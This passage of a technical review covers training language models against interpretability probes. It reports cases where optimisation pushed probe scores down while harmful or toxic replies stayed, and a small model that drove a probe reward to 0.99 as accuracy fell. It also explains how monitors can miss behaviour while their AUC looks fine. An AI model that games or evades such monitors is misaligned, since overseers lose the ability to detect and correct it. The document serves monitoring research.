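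The penalty had no clear effect on behaviour. Training on toxic text without it gave toxicity rates of 0.38 and 0.40 in two experiments, so the rate of 0.35 with the penalty is within the noise. Making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger didn't reliably reduce toxicity further. The target probe's AUC fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.942, which is consistent with the model changing its activations more than its replies. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic replies alike, so their order barely changed. If so, a monitor with a fixed threshold would miss more toxic replies even though its AUC stayed high.

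### Choosing sentences by probe score

Kortukov and colleagues used their probes for future behaviour to choose each sentence of a model's reply, without changing the model's weights. The model generated ten candidates for the next sentence, and a small neural-network probe predicted the behaviour rate from the activations after each one. They kept the candidate with the highest or lowest predicted rate and repeated the process until the reply ended.

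Choosing among ten candidates for each sentence is much stronger selection than choosing among ten finished replies. Over 40 sentences, it can produce a KL divergence of up to 56 from the model's normal outputs, compared with at most 1.4 when choosing among finished replies.

Despite this pressure, the average behaviour rate moved in the intended direction in all 48 tests, which covered four models, six behaviours and both directions. The table gives a few of the results. It lists the paper's "Refusal" figures as compliance because they measure compliance.

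| Model and behaviour | Lowest score chosen | No selection | Highest score chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, compliance | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, sycophancy | 13.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt injection | 72.7% | 79.3% | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, wealth-seeking | 6.3% | 7.7% | 25.3% |

These rates come from the replies' labels, not from the probe, so the selection did change behaviour. The smallest changes, such as the drop from 7.7% to 6.3%, could be due to chance. Choosing among more candidates had a stronger effect on average, and even choosing between two often helped. The tests therefore showed no general point at which stronger selection backfired.

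Some of the effect may come from the choice of the reply's last sentence. In a multiple-choice test, the ten candidates for that sentence may include both possible answers, in which case the probe only has to pick out the desired one. Using the probe to select only the reasoning sentences would show how much the earlier choices matter.

To measure quality, Kortukov and colleagues counted replies that did not follow the required format and excluded them from the behaviour rates. These made up no more than 3% of replies in 45 of the 48 tests. The exceptions were selection for wealth-seeking in gpt-oss-20b (18%) and selection for and against sycophancy in the DeepSeek model (15% and 8%). The exclusions can't explain the increases, because the rates for wealth-seeking and sycophancy would still have been about 21% and 80% if none of the excluded replies had shown the behaviour.

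They also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. On the DeepSeek model, sentence selection raised perplexity in one of 12 tests, while adding a difference-of-means direction to the activations raised it in nine. Low perplexity is expected with sentence selection because the model itself wrote every candidate. Low perplexity shows that the text stayed fluent, but it doesn't show that the reasoning or the facts stayed sound.

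On gpt-oss-20b, adding the direction ruined almost all replies in the tests of compliance, prompt injection and wealth-seeking, but sentence selection still worked. For the other three behaviours, adding the direction had the stronger effect. Sentence selection also takes more compute, because the model generates several candidates for each sentence it keeps.

### A small example of failure

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student course project at Stanford, tested a probe as the only reward for a model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles that a program can check. The linear probe predicted which solutions were correct with an AUC of about 0.98. Using it to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

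They then trained the model for 100 steps with the probe score as its reward. The average score and the accuracy stayed close together for about the first 30 steps, but by the end the score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99 and accuracy had fallen from 0.57 to 0.32. When the students multiplied the probe score by the result of the exact check, so that wrong answers could get only a small reward, accuracy did not collapse.

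The students used the probe's score only as a reward, so blocking gradients through a probe isn't enough to prevent failure. Unlike Goodfire, they read the probe on a copy of the model that they reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, and they had no separate checks on the text. With one small model and one task, the project can't show which of these differences mattered.

### The dispute over training against probes

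Wehner and Fritz also cite experiments in which models learned to lower a detector's score while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect. Some AI safety researchers call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". They want to reserve probes for auditing finished models, just as developers keep a test set out of training. If training removes every sign of deception that a probe can detect, the auditor can't tell whether the model has become honest or still deceives without triggering the probe.

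*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares training a model against a detection tool to natural selection. Each round of training removes the bad behaviours the tool catches, and later training produces new ones, so the remaining bad behaviours are increasingly those the tool misses. The post concludes that developers should run their evaluations on the model from before this training. That would preserve the tool's usefulness, but the evaluations would miss any problem that appeared only in the later version.

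Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that nobody has shown internal signals to be worse proxies than outputs. Internal signals might help with goals that are hard to specify from outputs, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason. He is unsure whether the technique would benefit the most capable models and wants experiments to find out.

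Nanda expects the risk to depend on how developers use the probe. He worries more about a penalty with gradients through the probe than about using the score only as a reward, because the gradients contain precise information about how to defeat the probe. He also worries more about a probe that developers refit every hundred steps or so than about a frozen one. If a model was trained against a frozen probe, an auditor can probably still fit a new one, but repeated refitting pushes the model towards activations that no probe of that kind can read. Nanda concedes that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

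The risk also depends on the goal of training. A model is less likely to learn to evade a probe if it can satisfy the probe by doing the task in an acceptable way. Nanda therefore expects that using probes to improve coding style, for example, would damage auditing less than using them to remove deception.

Commenters on the post dispute parts of its argument. One expects using a probe as a reward to be worse than training on its gradients, because gradients through one probe may defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning may find changes that defeat many. Another objects that companies will adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it causes harm. Nanda replies that other researchers could easily test for harm, and that damage to one kind of probe need not affect other interpretability tools.

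The available experiments don't settle the disagreement. The student project shows that a reward without gradients can fail, but it didn't compare the same probe with and without gradients. In the runs with a penalty, Wehner and Fritz's retrained probes fit Nanda's expectation about frozen probes, although those runs barely changed the model's behaviour. All these experiments used behaviours that a person or program could check from the text. Deception is harder to study because the text may not reveal it, so a tester may have no independent way to check whether a lower probe score means less deception.

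## Checking the signal during and after optimisation

The only way to know whether a score still predicts behaviour during training is to keep measuring the behaviour. Published experiments have used most of the steps in the procedure described here, but none has tested the whole procedure.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) shows a useful way to compare checkpoints. It tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on the same 76 tasks, with the same system prompt and scoring rule. GPT-4o scored the responses, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored them again to check GPT-4o's scores. However, the study used only one greedy response per task, which is too few to estimate a behaviour rate.

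For a model in training against a probe, the steps would be:

1. Before training, fix the prompts, sampling settings, judge and alarm threshold. Set aside a final group of prompts that nobody uses until the end.
2. Fit the target probe and at least one held-out probe on separate data, and record every measure below for the original model.
3. At each checkpoint, sample new replies, about ten per prompt.
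4. Label them with a judge that did not supply the probes' training labels, and check some by hand.
5. Compute the behaviour rate, the mean score, the AUC of both probes, the calibration slope and intercept, and the detection and false-alarm rates at the old threshold.
6. Fit a new probe to some of the new replies and test it on replies to other prompts.
7. Repeat the training without the probe in the objective, as a control.

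With 200 prompts, ten checkpoints and a control run, this comes to 40,000 replies to sample and label. Testing fewer checkpoints is a better way to reduce this work than reusing old replies, because a probe can do well on old text and badly on what the model now writes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example in which a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model was used to supply the reward. The probe was accurate on a fixed set of answers, but after 800 training steps it gave nearly the same reward to all four candidates in each of the eight groups examined, so it could hardly rank them. A probe on a smaller model gave more varied rewards and produced the better policy.

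### When AUC stays the same and the alarms stop

Suppose optimisation lowers every score by 3 on the log-odds scale. A score of 0.8 (log-odds 1.39) then becomes 0.17 (log-odds −1.61). The AUC stays the same because the order of the replies hasn't changed.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 replies, half of them refusals, shows what happens to the alarms. Within each group, the log-odds scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the mean is 2 for refusals and −2 for answers. These scores are perfectly calibrated before the shift.

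| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Mean score, all replies | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Mean score, refusals | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Mean score, answers | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.31 |
| Refusals caught at a threshold of 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| Answers flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 16% | 0.6% |
| Total alarms | 500 | 157 |

An operator who only counted alarms would think that refusals had dropped by more than two thirds, and checking AUC would not reveal the problem. The recalibration regression identifies the shift, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 3. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.047 restores the original detection and false-alarm rates.

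A lower mean score can also reflect a real improvement in behaviour. If training cut refusals from 50% to 10% without changing the scores within each group, the overall mean would fall from 0.50 to 0.28, but refusals would still average 0.78 and answers 0.22. The mean score should therefore be reported separately for responses the judge labels as refusals and those it labels as answers.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports something close to the shifted-score case. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests, and fine-tuned it with gradients through a frozen probe for harmful replies. The probe's average score fell for both harmful and benign replies until the probe flagged no harmful ones, but the two groups remained separable. The probe's loss went to zero, but the model's replies stayed harmful,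 averaging above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a reply helps with a harmful request.

A new linear probe fitted after this training had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 on the original model. The 0.90 comes from existing replies in the BeaverTails dataset, so it shows that the trained model's activations still separate harmful from benign text, but not how well a probe would rank the trained model's own replies.

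Conversely, a tester who watches the mean score may get little warning that AUC has fallen. Luo and colleagues cite a study of safety classifiers in which AUC fell from 0.85 to chance while mean confidence fell by only 14%.

### Reading the measures together

The table below applies to training meant to lower both the score and the behaviour. Its interpretations follow from the mechanisms of Goodhart failure and from separate experiments. Nobody has tested how often each pattern has the cause given here.

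| Behaviour rate | Mean score | Target-probe AUC | Held-out-probe AUC | Retrained-probe AUC | What it suggests | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | Training reduced the behaviour, and the score still ranks it | The judge misses a new form of the behaviour; many replies are now unusable |
| Steady | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | Scores have shifted past the old threshold | Ordinary drift from fine-tuning |
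| Steady | Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady | Training has defeated the target probe only | Drift that happens to affect this probe; chance |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady | Activations have changed more widely, but a linear probe can still read the behaviour | Ordinary drift |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Linear probes can no longer read the behaviour at this layer | Too little data for the new probe; the information is now in another layer |
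| Rises | Falls | Any | Any | Any | Optimisation is making the behaviour worse | The judge mistakes new wording for the behaviour |
| Near zero | Falls | Erratic | Erratic | Erratic | Nothing about ranking | Too few cases to estimate any AUC |

Drift appears often in the last column because fine-tuning changes activations even when nobody optimises against a probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes lost accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, and that retraining them recovered most of the loss. Fine-tuning for privacy hurt privacy probes most, while safety fine-tuning left a probe for refusal and compliance comparatively stable. Probe design also made a difference in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), where one design's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, while another's was still about 0.75 on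 the final one.

The control run is the best way to separate drift from Goodhart failure. If the held-out probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 in both runs, optimising against the probe probably didn't cause the fall. If it falls only when the probe is in the objective, drift alone probably doesn't explain it. The comparison is less clear when the two runs change the model by different amounts, so the tester should also compare checkpoints with similar KL divergence from the original model.

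The same update can also affect a probe's accuracy and its false-alarm rate differently. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes fitted to Qwen2.5-7B were less accurate at most layers of its instruction-tuned version. In the paper's own test of that update, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold changed by less than a factor of two. The paper also cites a study of compressed models in which a probe for harmful prompts kept its AUC, but the preserved AUC did not guarantee that the model still refused those prompts.

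Successful training makes the AUC harder to estimate, because it leaves fewer examples of the behaviour. With 1,000 independent replies, 200 of which show the behaviour, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.015. If only five show it, the standard error is about 0.09, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.75 could easily be chance. Sampling more replies to the prompts that still produce the behaviour helps, although the AUC then applies only to those prompts. Researchers can use old examples of the behaviour to test whether the new model still represents it, but not whether the probe catches its current form.

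When a behaviour becomes less common during training, the replies themselves still need to be checked. In the experiments that trained models against harmfulness probes, harmful replies became much less common when the probes were updated throughout training. At the selected checkpoints, however, at most 1% of replies to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Many of the others were disrupted text, especially on Mistral 7B, and some turned the request into something harmless, such as a recipe for a "bomb dish". These checkpoints had kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three standard benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone would not have revealed the disrupted replies.

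### Stopping, recalibrating and retraining

Training should stop when the score keeps improving but the sampled behaviour has stopped improving by more than its sampling error. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes eight runs, each of which trained a generator to write datasets that would give a model a particular behaviour, such as a preference for academia. The proxy objective rose in all eight runs, but in seven of them the measured behaviour peaked between steps 20 and 50 and then declined. By step 100, the preference for academia had dropped from 0.163 to 0.077. Stopping early gives up any improvement that might have come later, and a dip caused by sampling noise can end a good run. Sampling again from the last two or three checkpoints before deciding reduces that risk.

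If only the scores have shifted, recalibration is enough, but it needs labelled replies from the new checkpoint. Further training against the same probe can also make the new threshold obsolete. Wehner and Fritz expected a lower threshold to restore much of their toxicity probe's accuracy. A correction can work without new labels, but not reliably. When Luo and colleagues reused a calibration map on WildJailbreak, F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) rose from 0.559 to 0.667, close to the 0.678 of the best possible threshold. The same map made results worse on the round-trip translations.

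An old probe whose AUC has fallen needs to be replaced or realigned. Realignment runs the same texts through the original and trained models and fits a linear map, with an offset, from the trained model's activations to the original model's. The old probe is then applied to the mapped activations. This needs no behaviour labels, and in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) it restored probes' performance after drift in all nine cases. The paper also describes representation collapse, in which the activations lose the information the probe needs. Newly trained probes then lose accuracy too, and realignment can't fix this.

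Retraining takes more effort because it needs labelled examples of the behaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that training may need only a few, but its test sets had equal numbers of cases with and without the behaviour. A tester with five new cases could perhaps train a probe on them, but would have none left to test it on.

Using the retrained probe as the next target is a separate decision, because it is the repeated refitting that Nanda warns about. In the harmfulness experiments, researchers updated the target after each of 50 training steps. Fresh linear probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 at the selected checkpoints, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. Some later layers became harder for probes to read when the researchers trained each new target from scratch. The signal could still degrade more in a run longer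 than 50 steps, and these AUCs also come from fixed texts.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as in Goodfire's hallucination experiment, avoids drift in the probe's inputs, but it requires memory for a second model and another pass over every reply. It also can't detect a change in the trained model that doesn't affect the text. If the trained model writes the same sentence for a different reason, the score stays the same. Perfect realignment would have this limitation too, since it would give every text the score it had on the original model.

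### Keeping a signal out of training

A held-out probe is most useful when it does not influence training, including the choice of checkpoint. This means giving up a signal that might have improved the model.

Choosing checkpoints by a score is a form of best-of-$n$ selection. If 20 checkpoints all have a true behaviour rate of 10% and a tester measures each on 100 independent replies, the lowest measured rate will be about 5% on average, by chance. In the study of generated training data, researchers chose each checkpoint using the average result from only three datasets. When they drew 256 datasets from each chosen checkpoint, the average was lower than in the original three for all eight behaviours.

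Fresh samples remove this sampling luck, but not a flaw that the probes share. If the held-out probe also misses polite refusals, choosing the checkpoint it scores lowest favours models that refuse politely, however many replies the tester draws. This bias grows when a team checks the same probe across many runs and changes the training recipe each time.

Selection is still much weaker than training on the score. In *Validating Against a Misalignment Detector Is Very Different*, a 2025 post, Matt MacDermott gives an example in which 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, one that has the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a developer trains models from random ideas until one passes, the chance that it is aligned is

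$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5.$$

If the developer instead trains on a test that is easy to circumvent, nearly every model may pass, and the chance stays near 10%. To reach the 50% chance, the developer has to train between five and six models on average, because only 18% pass.

A reply, *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy*, argues that training on the test can still be better if it makes aligned models more common. If training raised their share from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, which is better than 50%. The reply also objects that training runs are not independent. Ideas from the same community may share the same flaw, and each failure is evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than the developer thought. Checkpoints from a single run are even more closely related,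 so MacDermott's calculation does not apply directly to them.

The safest approach is to choose checkpoints by judged behaviour on development prompts, then use the held-out probe and the final prompts once. For example, *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), which is not about probes, compared checkpoints on 150 development examples and fixed its choice before evaluating the model on 945 others.

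The study of harmfulness probes used separate prompts to choose and test checkpoints for only one of its two goals. For harmfulness, the researchers chose checkpoints on 100 prompts and tested them on 40 others. For honesty, they appear to have chosen checkpoints and reported results on the same 100 prompts, where honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. If they compared all 30 training steps, selection alone could have raised the honesty score by up to about 0.10, which would account for much of the 0.16 gain with one probe but not of the 0.28 gain with the set.
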